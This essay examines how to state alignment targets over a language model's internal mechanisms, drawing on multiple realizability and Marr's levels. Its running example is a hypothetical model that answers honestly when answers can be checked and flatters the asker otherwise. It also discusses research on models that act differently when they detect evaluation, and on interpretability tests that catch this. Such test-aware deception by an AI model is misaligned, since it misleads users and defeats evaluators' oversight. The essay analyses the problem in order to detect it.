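# Multiple realizability and the level at which to state alignment targets over an AI system's internal mechanisms

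## What a target over internal mechanisms is, and why behaviour does not fix the mechanism

An alignment target is a property that developers try to give an AI system and then check for. Most targets concern behaviour. For example, the system should refuse to help with a bioweapon, or admit when it has no answer, and a tester can check this by sending it requests and reading the replies. Mechanism-based targets refer to the system's internal computation, not only to its behaviour. For example, a developer may want a language model's answer to depend on what the model represents as true, not on what the person asking would like to hear.

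A target over internal mechanisms is hard to write down because a neural network's inner workings emerge in training rather than by design, and two networks can produce the same behaviour through quite different mechanisms. Philosophers of mind met the same difficulty in the 1960s, when they asked whether pain could be one particular brain state. They use the term multiple realizability to mean that different underlying structures can produce the same function or state. One structure can also take part in several functions. So a system that does the right thing through a different structure would fail a target that names a particular one, and a system in which the named structure serves a bad end might pass.

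### Two systems with the same test results

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and let four variables take the value 1 or 0:

- T is 1 if the model represents "yes" as the true answer.
- P is 1 if "yes" is what the asker wants to hear, as far as the model can tell.
- M is 1 if the model "thinks" that somebody can check the answer, in the loose sense that some internal state of the model tracks this.
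- A is 1 if the model answers "yes".

The honesty target is that A depends on T and not on P. System H meets it by following the rule A = T. System K switches between two rules, A = T when M = 1 and A = P when M = 0.

| M | T | P | Answer of H | Answer of K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The four cases with T = 0 mirror these, so H and K differ in two of the eight combinations. In both, nobody can check and the truth, as the model represents it, is unwelcome.

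A tester who marks answers against a key can only use questions that have a key. If the model recognises them as such, every test question has M = 1, and H and K earn the same mark however long the test goes on. They even make the same mistakes. (A mistake of that sort does not breach the target. T is what the model represents as true, which may be false, and a model that passes on its own error is still honest.)

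A cleverer test is to ask the model the same uncheckable question twice, changing only the hints about what the asker hopes to hear. H gives the same answer both times and K changes its answer, so the tester can tell them apart without an answer key. The test is well worth doing, and it works against K exactly as written, provided M stays at 0 during the comparison. But a slightly different K, whose M also turns to 1 whenever the hints look planted, would pass. The verdict therefore depends on an assumption about M, which is inside the model.

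### What more testing buys

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turned this kind of reasoning into a theorem. A tester observes a model on a finite set of conversations. The model's policy, the probability it gives to each possible action, depends on the conversation so far and on a signal z, which is anything the model can observe that correlates with being tested. Two models can have the same policy on every tested conversation, for every value z takes during the test, but differ elsewhere. The probability of a given test transcript is the product of the probabilities of the tester's and the model's moves, averaged over z. All of these are the same for both models, so both produce every transcript with the same probability. Any score computed from the transcripts therefore has the same distribution for both, and no rule for telling the models apart can beat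 guessing.

The proof is short because it assumes that two such models exist, which is nearly all it needs. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that the result is conditional and that tests remain good evidence about behaviour within the range they cover. The remaining question is whether training produces models like K. Santos-Grueiro gives one example, using ordinary supervised training to fine-tune a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt openly signals an evaluation and to diverge when the prompt conveys the same intent only implicitly. This is good evidence that such a model can exist, but the model was trained to behave this way on purpose, so it is hardly any evidence about how often one arises unplanned.

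The same paper also limits how differently a K-like model can act in tests and in use. The gap is the largest difference in probability that the two settings give to any set of actions. If both settings are equally likely beforehand, the gap is at most √(2I), where I is the information that z carries about which setting the model is in, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). There can be no gap when I = 0, but it can still reach about 14 percentage points when I = 0.01.

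That suggests making tests look as much like real use as possible, but doing so has limited use for the honesty target. M need not come from a giveaway in the test's formatting, because whether anybody can check an answer depends largely on the question. A test with an answer key contains only checkable questions, so it leaves out the uncheckable ones that come up in real use.

Testers cannot produce some inputs at all. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), Evan Hubinger borrows Paul Christiano's example of a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody was known to have factored. Somebody might well publish those factors after the model's release. Hubinger's earlier post, *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (evhub, 2019), argues that verifying a behavioural property requires testing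 every input, whereas one can verify a mechanistic property by inspecting the model.

The contrast is slightly oversimplified, because an inspector sees only what the tools can read. Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to show that an internal feature corresponds to robust alignment and not to a heuristic that happens to hold under test. But inspection still gives a different kind of evidence from behaviour, which is the reason to want mechanism-based targets.

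### The parts of a network

The usual design for a language model is the transformer, which splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. The lists pass through a stack of layers, often dozens. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, so that the list for "it" can include information from a noun several words earlier. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block then works on each token's list separately and combines its numbers into new ones. The heads and the MLP block both add their results to the token's list, which then passes to the next layer.

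Training fixes the network's weights, the numbers that govern these operations. An activation is the value of a unit in the network on a given input, so it changes with the input. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, such as "this text is French". The honesty target assumes that the network also represents "this statement is true". Features are often directions, meaning that a weighted combination of many activations represents the property and no single unit does. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers believe produces a behaviour.

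Researchers intervene on a network to find out whether a part matters. They set an internal variable to a chosen value and observe the effect. Ablation disables a part, typically by setting its activations to zero or to their average. In patching, researchers run the network on one input but replace some of its activations with ones recorded on another input.

If someone has found the activations that carry M in system K, they can record them on a quiz question with a known answer, then patch them into a question that nobody can check and on which T and P differ. K's answer flips from P to T, while the corresponding patch in H changes nothing, whether or not H represents M. One patch therefore distinguishes K from H, which no number of quiz questions could do. The test depends on the activations carrying M and nothing else, and most of the difficulty is in establishing that.

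### One function, many structures

The classic argument for multiple realizability attacked the theory that pain is a brain state. Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, argued that a defender of the theory has to find a physical-chemical state that occurs in every creature in pain, whether its brain is that of a mammal, a reptile or an octopus, and that could not occur in any creature incapable of pain. The theory was also supposed to cover every other psychological state, so it is false if a mammal and an octopus can both be hungry and hunger has a different physical correlate in each. Putnam granted that evolution might have produced the same structure twice, as it more or less did with the eyes of the two animals, but he thought this an ambitious thing to assume. He hypothesized instead that pain is a functional state of the whole organism, meaning a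 state identified by its relations to inputs, outputs and other states, whatever it consists of physically.

Putnam also treated similar behaviour in two systems as some reason to suspect similar functional organisation, and a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical detail. Both inferences can fail in a network. H and K differ in functional organisation because K contains a switch that H lacks, but a finite test may miss this difference. Two networks that both follow A = T have the same organisation at that level of description, but their circuits may have little in common. Each of those circuits is a realization of H, a particular structure that produces the function. A well-made honesty target must accept every realization of H and reject every realization of K.

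A target that listed the acceptable circuits would leave out what made them acceptable, and it would not cover the next network, which may have a circuit that nobody has seen before. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, describes a similar problem with money. Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good, is a generalisation about monetary exchanges, which people make with strings of wampum, with dollar bills or by signing a cheque. A physical description that covered all of these would be a wildly disjunctive list, and it would not show what they have in common as exchanges. Fodor thought it entirely possible that nervous systems also reach a given psychological end by many neurological means.

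The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* uses the familiar example of software, since no single physical process takes place on all the hardware that can run a "copy" operation. For alignment, it hardly matters which chips a model runs on. The problem is variation in the circuits that training produces, which may occur even within a single network. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes a more radical form of the thesis, in which one individual realizes the same mental state in different ways at different times. The philosopher Terence Horgan went further, allowing that one person's nervous system, as it is at a single moment, could realize the same state in more than one way. A network with fixed weights might likewise use one mechanism to answer history questions and another to answer medical questions. Philosophers have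 since disputed how many genuine cases of multiple realization there are, but anyone writing an alignment target has to allow for the possibility.

Conversely, one physical system can realize many different automata at once, each under its own description, as Putnam noted in passing. Similarly, one part of a network can serve several functions. For example, the activations that carry P, an estimate of what the asker hopes to hear, are also useful to an honest model, which needs such an estimate to break bad news gently. Finding P inside a model is therefore no evidence of dishonesty, and ablating P might make H tactless without making it any more honest. So the target has to concern what A depends on, rather than whether P is present.

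### Who has proposed targets over internals

In his 2019 posts, Hubinger considered several candidates for the property that is easiest to train and verify, among those that would make any high-reward model safe. One candidate applies to an agent that plans using an internal model of the world. The agent would treat a certain part of that model as off limits for optimisation, for example the part about whether humans will shut it down. Hubinger compares this to a "stop gradient", which blocks the learning signal from passing through part of a network. Like the honesty target, this candidate requires that a particular dependence be absent.

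*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* adds a list of what an overseer would need to see inside a model, including the facts that feed into an output, the factors that most affect the model's decisions, and the goal of any internal search. Hubinger did not claim that tools for this existed. He thought the scheme depended most critically on whether a competitive model could be transparent enough for an overseer to confirm that it was behaving well.

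John Wentworth's proposal in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) would skip the checking and write the target directly into the model. Developers would find the model's own concept for whatever they want, find the internal search process that selects its plans, and point the search at that concept. Commenters doubted that trained models contain such a search. One cited the chess engine Stockfish, which gets much of its speed from heuristics that are good only for winning, so anyone who wanted it to maximise its number of pawns would have to build new heuristics. In terms of multiple realizability, the proposal relies on one realization of goal-directed behaviour, a general search with a replaceable goal. A system that gets the same results from many specialised heuristics has no separate goal to replace. Wentworth thought the method too fragile for a superintelligence. Neither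 he nor Hubinger reports trying their proposals on a trained model.

AI companies have begun to measure something similar. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes pervasive misalignment from context-dependent misalignment, and K belongs to the second category. The report argues that unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. For context-dependent misalignment, it argues that the expected harm is low, and it lists as one limitation of its case that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

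Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from November 2026, reports a measurement of a property related to M. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for whether the model internally treats the situation as a test and lets this affect what it does. A score of 6 or more requires internal readouts that connect this internal state to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for the older Opus 5.

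In its constitution for Claude, which cheema quotes, Anthropic asks for consistent behaviour "whether or not you think you're being tested". This is close to a mechanism-based target, since it requires that behaviour not vary with an internal state, and K would violate it. The audit score cannot show whether Mythos 5.2 meets this requirement, because a model that grew more careful under test could get the same score as one that grew more careless. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour when the model is aware of being tested.

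## Choosing a level: the target written at each of Marr's three levels

Anyone who writes a target over a model's internals has to choose its level of abstraction, meaning how much low-level detail to include. The target "The answer depends on what the model represents as true" mentions no layers or weights, while a more detailed target might describe one direction in one layer. The usual vocabulary for these levels comes from David Marr, who studied vision in brains and computers. In *Vision* (1982), he argued that completely understanding an information-processing device requires describing it at three levels, which researchers now call computational, algorithmic and implementational.

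### Marr's cash register

Marr's example is the cash register at a supermarket checkout. The computational level covers what the device computes and why. A register adds, and Marr explained why it adds rather than multiplies by listing what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing costs nothing. The order of the goods makes no difference to the total, and neither does paying for them in two piles. Returning an item for a refund brings the spending back to zero. Marr turned these expectations into four algebraic properties and concluded that they define addition. (They don't quite. A register that went back to zero at every $1,000 would have the same four properties, so a list of sensible constraints can let in a device that nobody wanted.)

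The algorithmic level covers how the device represents its inputs and outputs and the steps it uses to get from one to the other. The register might use decimal digits and add from the right, carrying whenever a column passes 9, or it might use binary. The choice matters because every notation makes some information easy to see and other information harder to see. For example, a power of 10 is easy to recognize in decimal but hard to recognize in binary, and the reverse is true for a power of 2.

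The implementational level consists of the parts that carry out the steps. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm as the register's transistors. Marr also mentions a noughts and crosses computer built from Tinkertoys (a children's wooden construction set), which plays by the standard method that cannot lose. In a language model, the parts at this level are the weights, activations and layers.

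Marr described the levels as "coupled, but only loosely", with a wide choice available at each. This allows two kinds of multiple realizability, since many algorithms can compute the same function, as networks trained on modular arithmetic have shown, and an algorithm can be implemented in many ways.

### The computational version

At the computational level, the honesty target is for the model to give, for every question, the answer its evidence best supports. The evidence is whatever the model got from its training data and the prompt.

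This can be made more exact, but it then covers fewer questions. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) defines the recall of facts as a formal problem. A fact is a triple of subject, relation and attribute, such as France, capital, Paris. The model receives a triple with the attribute missing and must return a completion that belongs to a fixed set of facts. Somebody has to supply that set, and no such set exists for questions that nobody can check. "Best supported by the evidence" covers those questions too, but it is much vaguer.

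Any system whose answers are correct meets the computational version of the target, even one with no representation of truth, such as a huge, accurate table of stored answers. K, the system from the earlier example that tells askers what they want to hear when nobody can check, fails it. An honest model that always reports what it represents as true also fails if it weighs its evidence badly. This version therefore requires more competence than honesty does, but it puts fewer constraints on the mechanism that produces the answers.

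The evidence at the computational level is behavioural, and some of it is quite informative. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) matches each of Marr's levels with methods from cognitive science. At the computational level, it starts from the training objective, because that is what people understand best about a language model. A model that learned to predict text should do better when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant. McCoy and colleagues found this in GPT-4, a model from 2023. When it counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because people write 30 more often.

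GPT-4 may have miscounted, or it may have counted to 29 and then written the more common number. Either way it fails the computational version, but only the second would be a breach of honesty, and we can't tell from the scores which happened. The model's tendency to write probable text is also a cause that the honesty target's variables leave out. It is distinct from the truth as the model represents it (T), what the asker hopes to hear (P), and the model's sense that somebody can check (M).

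Ku and colleagues also describe tests that need no answer key. For example, the probabilities a model gives to a statement and to its negation should add up to 1, and GPT-4's judgements systematically broke rules of this kind. Such tests are useful for questions whose answers can't be checked, since incoherent answers cannot all be the best supported ones. Coherent answers prove much less, because a model that flatters the asker can also be coherent. If the asker hopes to hear "yes", the model can give a high probability to the statement and a correspondingly low one to its negation.

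The computational version gives us no assurance about inputs outside the test, for the reasons that Santos-Grueiro's theorem makes precise. Even if the developers trained the model to be honest, honesty may not be what it computes. Inferring what a system computes from what it was shaped to do relies on assumptions that Anderson (1990) identified in Marr's similar reasoning about vision. According to *The Adaptive Character of Thought*, studying the problem tells us about vision only if vision is a solution to that problem, the best solution is largely unique, and something forced vision to adopt it. The last condition is doubtful for honesty. People who rate a model's answers during training may prefer the ones they hoped for, and where they cannot check, such ratings would reward K at least as much as an honest model.

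In *Beyond Single-Level Accounts*, Cooper and Peebles (2015) argue that computational-level theories are hard to refute because the theorist can blame any failed prediction on limits of memory or attention. They cite simulations of people learning to diagnose diseases from symptoms, in which a Bayesian model, an associative model and a hypothesis-testing model all reproduced the main effects once each had suitable extra assumptions. Similarly, a developer who claims that evidence governs a model's answers can keep that claim by attributing any wrong answer to a slip or an awkward prompt. Developers should therefore state how much error a computational target tolerates before anyone runs the tests.

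### The algorithmic version

At the algorithmic level, the honesty target requires the model's answer, A, to depend on T and not on P or M. This version accepts every realization of the rule A = T, whichever layers and circuits carry it out. It accepts the honest blunderer and rejects the table of stored answers, which contains no T. The computational version rejects the blunderer and accepts the table, so the algorithmic version is not just a more detailed statement of the same target.

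Vilas and colleagues give an example of a description at this level, inspired by work by Chughtai and colleagues on how language models recall facts. The model boosts the attributes associated with the subject, with the relation and with the pair, then combines the scores and outputs the attribute with the highest score. Asked for the capital of France, it boosts things to do with France and the names of capitals, and Paris scores highest. None of these steps depends on the asker's hopes. A model that answered this way, with no other influence on the output, would meet the target, with T as the top-scoring attribute.

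To verify the algorithmic version, a researcher has to show that the answer changes when T is changed with P and M held fixed, and stays the same when P or M is changed with T held fixed. Causal abstraction formalizes this test. The researcher can make some of these changes from outside the system. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) treats prompting and work on activations as causal interventions at different levels of the system. On that view, the earlier test with changed hints is an intervention on P, though it may also alter M.

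Error patterns are weaker evidence but still useful. Marr pointed out that different algorithms tend to fail in different ways at the limits of their performance. He and Tomaso Poggio abandoned their first algorithm for stereo vision largely because of how people performed in perceptual experiments, but they kept their computational theory. Ku and colleagues adapt a test that psychologists use for attitudes people won't admit to. GPT-4 often paired "Julia" with words like *home* and *wedding* and "Ben" with *office* and *salary*, yet when asked directly whether women are poor at management, it advised against stereotyping. One would look for a similar gap between direct answers and indirect measures in a model whose answers do not follow T. But a model could have absorbed the word pairings from its training text while representing the stereotype as false, in which case its direct answer would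 be honest.

The closest published match to this version of the target is in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024), which discusses deception at each of Marr's levels. Its questions at the algorithmic level include how a model represents the true state of the world, how it represents an intention to deceive, and how the two combine to determine the output. The paper also raises the possibility that a model might use different algorithms for different cases of deception. If so, verifying the target on history questions would be little evidence that it holds on medical ones. The paper proposes a research plan and reports no results of its own on deception.

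The algorithmic version ignores low-level differences, some of which may matter. Suppose that in a model C, one component pushes the answer towards P and a later component exactly cancels the push. Overall, A follows T, so C meets the target just as well as H, the simple honest system. But further training that weakened the later component would make C a flatterer, while H has no such push. Somebody who looks only at how A depends on T, P and M will not predict this.

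### The implementational version

At the implementational level, the target names parts of a particular network. A hypothetical example is that a certain direction in the activations of layer 20 drives the answer. Such directions do exist in real models. Ku and colleagues cite work by Marks and Tegmark showing that language models represent truth values in the geometry of their activations. They add that finding such a pattern does not establish that the model uses it; that requires an intervention.

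Only one set of weights and its copies can satisfy this version of the target. A researcher verifies it by pushing the activations along the direction and watching the answer change, which is the most concrete evidence available at any level. But on a quiz question, K's answer also follows T, so the same push would flip K's answer too. The test therefore doesn't rule out other drivers of the answer that take over when nobody can check. He et al. make a related point about swapping internal representations between inputs. A successful swap shows that the change was enough to alter the behaviour, but the same behaviour could also arise in other ways.

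Researchers can also locate information in a model without being able to control it. Vilas and colleagues cite a study by Hase and colleagues of a GPT model whose middle MLP layers carry factual information. Intervening on those layers did not reliably edit the facts. Vilas and colleagues suggest that researchers may have misjudged what the layers do because nobody had described step by step how the model produced its output.

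The implementational version can also go out of date. Retraining may move or remove the direction, and a new model may have no counterpart to "layer 20". The target then fails even if the new model is honest.

| Version | Systems it admits | Evidence that could verify it | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational: the answer is the one the evidence best supports | Any system with the right answers, whatever is inside | Scores, coherence tests, predictions from the training objective | Any check on untested inputs |
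| Algorithmic: A depends on T, and not on P or M | Every realization of A = T, including honest models that make mistakes | Interventions on T, P and M; patterns of error | Low-level differences, such as a push towards P that something else cancels |
| Implementational: a named direction in a named layer drives the answer | One network with fixed weights | Interventions on that direction | Any hold on a retrained or different model |

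### Using the levels together

A target can be written at more than one level. Vilas and colleagues ask that accounts at different levels constrain one another, so that a change at one level prompts a revision of the rest. They cite the study of speech as a precedent. Neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits take part in processing speech, but they understood each circuit's role only after theorists had proposed the steps of the computation.

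The same approach works for the honesty target. If a researcher proposes a direction in layer 20 as T, the algorithmic version implies that it should track what the model treats as true on every topic, whether or not the answer is welcome. A direction that tracks how popular a statement is cannot be T. The architecture also constrains the algorithmic level. Within a single pass through a transformer, information moves only to later layers, so if the model has settled its answer by layer 15, nothing that first appears in layer 20 can have caused it.

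Vilas and colleagues also ask for severe tests, which a claim about a mechanism would probably fail if the mechanism were absent. They suggest trying the methods on systems whose design is already known. For the honesty target, this would mean training a model to behave like K and running the whole procedure on it. If the procedure passes that model, its results are not evidence about any other model.

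Their paper includes a safety use for each level. The computational level helps to formalise which capacities a system should or should not have, the algorithmic level concerns whether its algorithms are acceptable and guarantee safe behaviour, and the levels below concern how fragile the mechanisms are and how developers might edit them. This is close to a scheme for mechanism-based targets, but the paper is a position paper and calls the safety benefits of such research "currently more speculative" than those of curating training data. More recently, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) sorts research on explaining these models roughly by Marr's levels, and finds that existing approaches only partially explain processes simpler than the models' high-level abilities. Reporting what one represents as true, on any subject and to any asker, is probably more complex than those processes.

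### Do the levels fit neural networks?

Ku and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks blur the line between the algorithmic and implementational levels. In a conventional computer, the program is separate from the machine that runs it, whereas a network's weights both determine the steps of the calculation and carry them out. "T is a direction in the activations" could therefore be a claim about the format of a representation, which Marr placed at the algorithmic level, or a claim about numerical parts.

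Vilas and colleagues argued that the implementation level remains easy to recognise, because descriptions at that level use terms from the network's design, such as MLP layers, attention heads and activation functions.

By that test, "A depends on T, and not on P or M" is algorithmic, since it mentions no implementation details. The two levels become hard to separate again when someone checks the target, because they have to say which activations count as T, and that statement needs both vocabularies. So the objection has little force against the wording of the target, but more against the idea that anyone could verify it without looking at the implementation.

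The boundary between the computational and algorithmic levels also depends on how one describes the system. He et al. discuss image classifiers that recognise objects by texture, whereas people rely more on shape. One can reasonably say either that people and classifiers perform the same computation, recognising objects, by different algorithms, or that the classifier performs a different computation, recognising objects by texture. The honesty target has the same ambiguity, because A = T is itself a mapping from inputs to an output. According to Cooper and Peebles, Marr applied the computational level to components such as the retina as well as to whole agents. On that reading, the algorithmic version of the honesty target is a computational description of one component, the model's last stage, which turns T into an answer.

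Writing a target as a formula doesn't determine its level either. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, observe that Bayes' rule can describe the best solution to a problem or the steps someone follows to solve it, and that behaviour that fits the rule doesn't prove that someone follows those steps. A target should therefore write out its variables and state whether it covers only outputs or also the process that produces them, which matters much more than labelling the level.

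Another complaint is that three levels are too few. Marr's *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, a 1976 working paper, lists four, including one at which an algorithm is committed to particular mechanisms. Vilas and colleagues bring back a fourth level for "primitives", the basic operations from which a trained model builds its algorithms. Their example is a key-value memory, in which a key detects a pattern in the input and a value supplies the associated information. Ku and colleagues report that Newell and Anderson would divide the algorithmic level into the algorithms and the cognitive architecture that runs them.

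Under that division, a target could also cover every transformer of a given design and require that the model's representation of T at the end of the question feed into the answer. Such a target would be more likely to still apply after retraining than one that names layer 20, and it would specify where to look more precisely than the plain algorithmic version.

*The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980) also added a level at the top, above the devices, circuits, logic and programs that computer scientists already used to describe machines. At this level, the machine is an agent with knowledge and goals, and it chooses actions it knows will lead to its goals. In these terms, H's goal is to inform the asker, and K's is to please the asker without getting caught. This is a natural way to express what is wrong with K, but it doesn't help to detect K, because Newell defined the knowledge level so that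 an agent's behaviour can be predicted without knowing its internal structure. The tester still has to rely on behaviour for evidence.

Newell also held in his address that a system with a description at one level need not have one at the level above, which is more troubling for mechanism-based targets. Not every electronic circuit can be described as a system of logic gates. Likewise, a network may have no internal state that can properly be called T, in which case the algorithmic version of the target does not apply. Whether it applies has to be established for each model. Newell also regarded all levels as approximations, in which errors at a lower level cause behaviour that the higher level cannot explain. Even a model with the right algorithm may therefore occasionally give an answer that contradicts T, so an algorithmic target needs a stated tolerance, just as a computational one does.

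Adding levels to Marr's three gives finer options but doesn't change how to choose among them. He et al. defend Marr's scheme only as one useful scheme among several, and someone writing a target doesn't need a stronger defense than that.

### A rule for choosing

A target's intended use should determine the level at which it is written. A reasonable rule is to write the target at the most abstract level where the available evidence can distinguish acceptable systems from unacceptable ones, and to add lower-level detail only where the use requires it. This is a recommendation, not a description of what developers do now.

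A customer comparing models from companies that keep their weights private can observe only behaviour, so the customer should use the computational version and claim nothing about kinds of question that the tests did not cover. Deciding whether to trust a model's answers where nobody can check them requires the algorithmic version and access to the model's internals. The computational version is no use for this, because H and K differ only on questions whose answers nobody can check. A team that wants to monitor or edit one deployed model needs the implementational version, since a monitor has to read particular activations. The team should keep the algorithmic version too, because it explains why they are watching that direction, and they should look for the direction again whenever the weights change. A developer who plans to train the model further has to worry about C, so their algorithmic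 version needs an extra clause saying that no component may push the answer towards P, even if another component cancels the push.

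## Deciding when two mechanisms count as the same

The algorithmic version of the honesty target allows any circuit that makes the answer follow T, what the model represents as true. A researcher who checks a second model therefore has to decide whether its circuit is a new realization or the first model's circuit with trivial differences. If the mechanism is the same, tests on the first model are also evidence about the second; otherwise, the researcher has to redo most of the testing.

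Philosophers have argued for decades about when two realizations differ, mostly using pain and brains as examples. Since 2023, interpretability researchers have had much the same argument about small networks that do arithmetic, which are simple enough to analyze completely.

### Jade

*Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (Kim, 1992) compares multiply realized states with jade. The name covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have different molecular structures. Suppose geologists have examined many samples of jade, all green, and then learn from their records that every sample was jadeite. They have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite, so they have not confirmed that jade is green. A proper scientific kind lets people infer from examined cases to unexamined ones, and jade does not.

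Kim argued that pain is in the same position if its realizations differ as much as philosophers suppose. On his view, an instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realizes it, so findings about human pain need not hold for octopuses. Opponents of reduction had refused to treat "brain state 1 or brain state 2 or ..." as a scientific kind. Kim replied that pain and this disjunction necessarily occur together, so any reason to deny that the disjunction is a scientific kind applies equally to pain. He concluded that psychology should look for local theories, one for each kind of physical structure.

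Ron McClamrock's reply, *Emergence Unscathed*, rejects Kim's verdict that multiply realizable kinds are "disqualified as proper scientific kinds." Jaworski, in *Multiple-Realizability, Explanation and the Disjunctive Move*, observes that anti-reductionists are confident that reduction cannot be rescued by identifying such a kind with the disjunction of its realizers, but that their arguments are often unsatisfactory.

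"Models that satisfy A = T" could turn out to be a kind like jade, which comprises two different minerals. Suppose a developer finds that fifty such models all stay honest after further training, and that all fifty have similar circuits. This is weak evidence that the earlier model C would stay honest too. C also satisfies A = T, but only because one component cancels another's push towards P, what the asker wants to hear.

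The category is still useful despite Kim's argument, because things that differ in most of their causal powers can share the ones that a particular prediction needs. In every realization of A = T, the answer depends on T in the same way, so any prediction that follows from that dependence alone holds for all of them. For example, a change in what the asker hopes to hear will not change the answer as long as T stays fixed. Predictions about further training do not follow from that dependence, so they need separate evidence for each kind of circuit.

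### Matching the grain

Bechtel and Mundale (1999), in *Multiple realizability revisited*, doubted that realizations differ as much as Kim and his opponents assumed. Neuroscientists map the brain by comparing species, and rely heavily on psychological measures to tell one area from another. A brain area, as neuroscientists define it, is therefore much less specific than the physical-chemical states philosophers had in mind.

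Bechtel and Mundale accused philosophers of describing the mind coarsely and the brain finely. "Hunger" applies to both a person and an octopus because it leaves out almost everything about how each finds food and when it stops eating. If we include those details, the two no longer share a psychological state. If we instead describe their brains as loosely as we describe their hunger, they may well share a brain state. The appearance of one state with many realizations comes largely from this difference in detail.

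This mistake is easy to make with networks. "A = T" is a very short description, whereas a description of a circuit may list dozens of attention heads and thousands of weights. If two mechanisms must match at that level of detail to count as the same, almost any two networks are different realizations, even if their training runs differed only in their random starting weights.

Aizawa (2009), in *Neuroscience and multiple realization*, disputed the argument from brain mapping, and McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, reopened the question with artificial networks. A network shares no anatomy with a brain, so anyone who claims that a language model and a person share a brain area, such as the prefrontal cortex, has to define that area entirely by its function. Executive function would then have a single realization, the prefrontal cortex, but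 multiple realization would have moved down a level, because the prefrontal cortex itself could consist of neurons or silicon.

McGrath and Russin also object to inferring from multiple realizability that psychology is independent of neuroscience. Bechtel and Mundale argued that multiple realization is false because it would make neuroscience irrelevant to psychology, and neuroscience is plainly relevant. The claim that it would make neuroscience irrelevant is weak, because multiple realization prevents us from identifying a type of mental state with a type of brain state but implies nothing about how best to study minds.

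In their example, people can play chess with plastic pieces or with coconuts in the sand, so no physical property makes something a pawn. But a spectator trying to work out the rules should still notice that the pieces in the front row all have the same size and shape. Similarly, even when a target allows any realization, researchers still have reason to examine the circuits, because their details are evidence of what the model computes.

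### Corkscrews

Lawrence Shapiro argued in *Multiple Realizations* (2000) that two realizations are distinct only if they differ in properties that contribute to the capacity in question. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour are not distinct realizations, since colour contributes nothing to removing a cork. Steel and aluminium versions of one design aren't either, provided both metals are rigid enough. A waiter's corkscrew, which has a single lever that braces against the rim of the bottle, and a corkscrew with two wings are distinct realizations because they pull the cork in different ways.

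Shapiro turned this into a dilemma. If two candidates do not differ in the relevant properties, they count as only one realization. If they do differ, they may have little in common beyond doing the same job, and there will be few interesting laws about them as a group. The second case is close to Kim's problem with jade.

Thomas Polger and Shapiro later set out four conditions in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). Slightly simplified, two things are a case of multiple realization only if:

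1. One system of classification puts them in the same kind.
2. Another system of classification puts them in different kinds.
3. The features that separate them in the second system are among those that make them alike in the first.
4. The difference between them is more than the ordinary variation that the first system allows within a kind.

Suppose two models both follow A = T. If they differ only in how they store French grammar, they fail the third condition, because that difference has nothing to do with why A follows T. If they differ only in that one circuit is noisier, so that A follows T 97% of the time in one model and 99% in the other, they fail the fourth.

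Applying these conditions requires specifying both systems of classification. With networks, the first is usually clear because the target supplies it. The second is a choice about how to describe circuits, and researchers studying the same networks have chosen differently.

### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock: three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add numbers from 0 to 58 and wrap around at p = 59. They focused on networks that place each number a on a circle, at the point

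E_a = (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p.

The whole number k is a frequency, which sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle. A network typically uses several circles with different frequencies.

The clock circuit, which Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, adds the two angles. From a and b it computes

(cos w(a + b), sin w(a + b)),

and it gives each possible answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

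The pizza circuit averages the two points instead:

½(E_a + E_b) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The average lies inside the circle, on a line at half the angle of the sum. The network then has to double that angle, which it can do with absolute values because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. The score for c is about |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c).

On an ordinary clock face with k = 1, the numbers 10 and 3 lie at 300° and 90°. The clock circuit adds these angles to get 390°, or 30°, which is the position of 1. The pizza circuit averages the two positions, which gives a point at 15°, 0.26 of the way from the centre to the edge. Doubling that angle also gives 30°. Both circuits get the right answer, but the pizza circuit gives it a score of 0.26, while the clock circuit gives it 1. With opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, the average is the centre,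 so the pizza circuit cannot identify the right sum. Additional circles with other frequencies largely make up for this.

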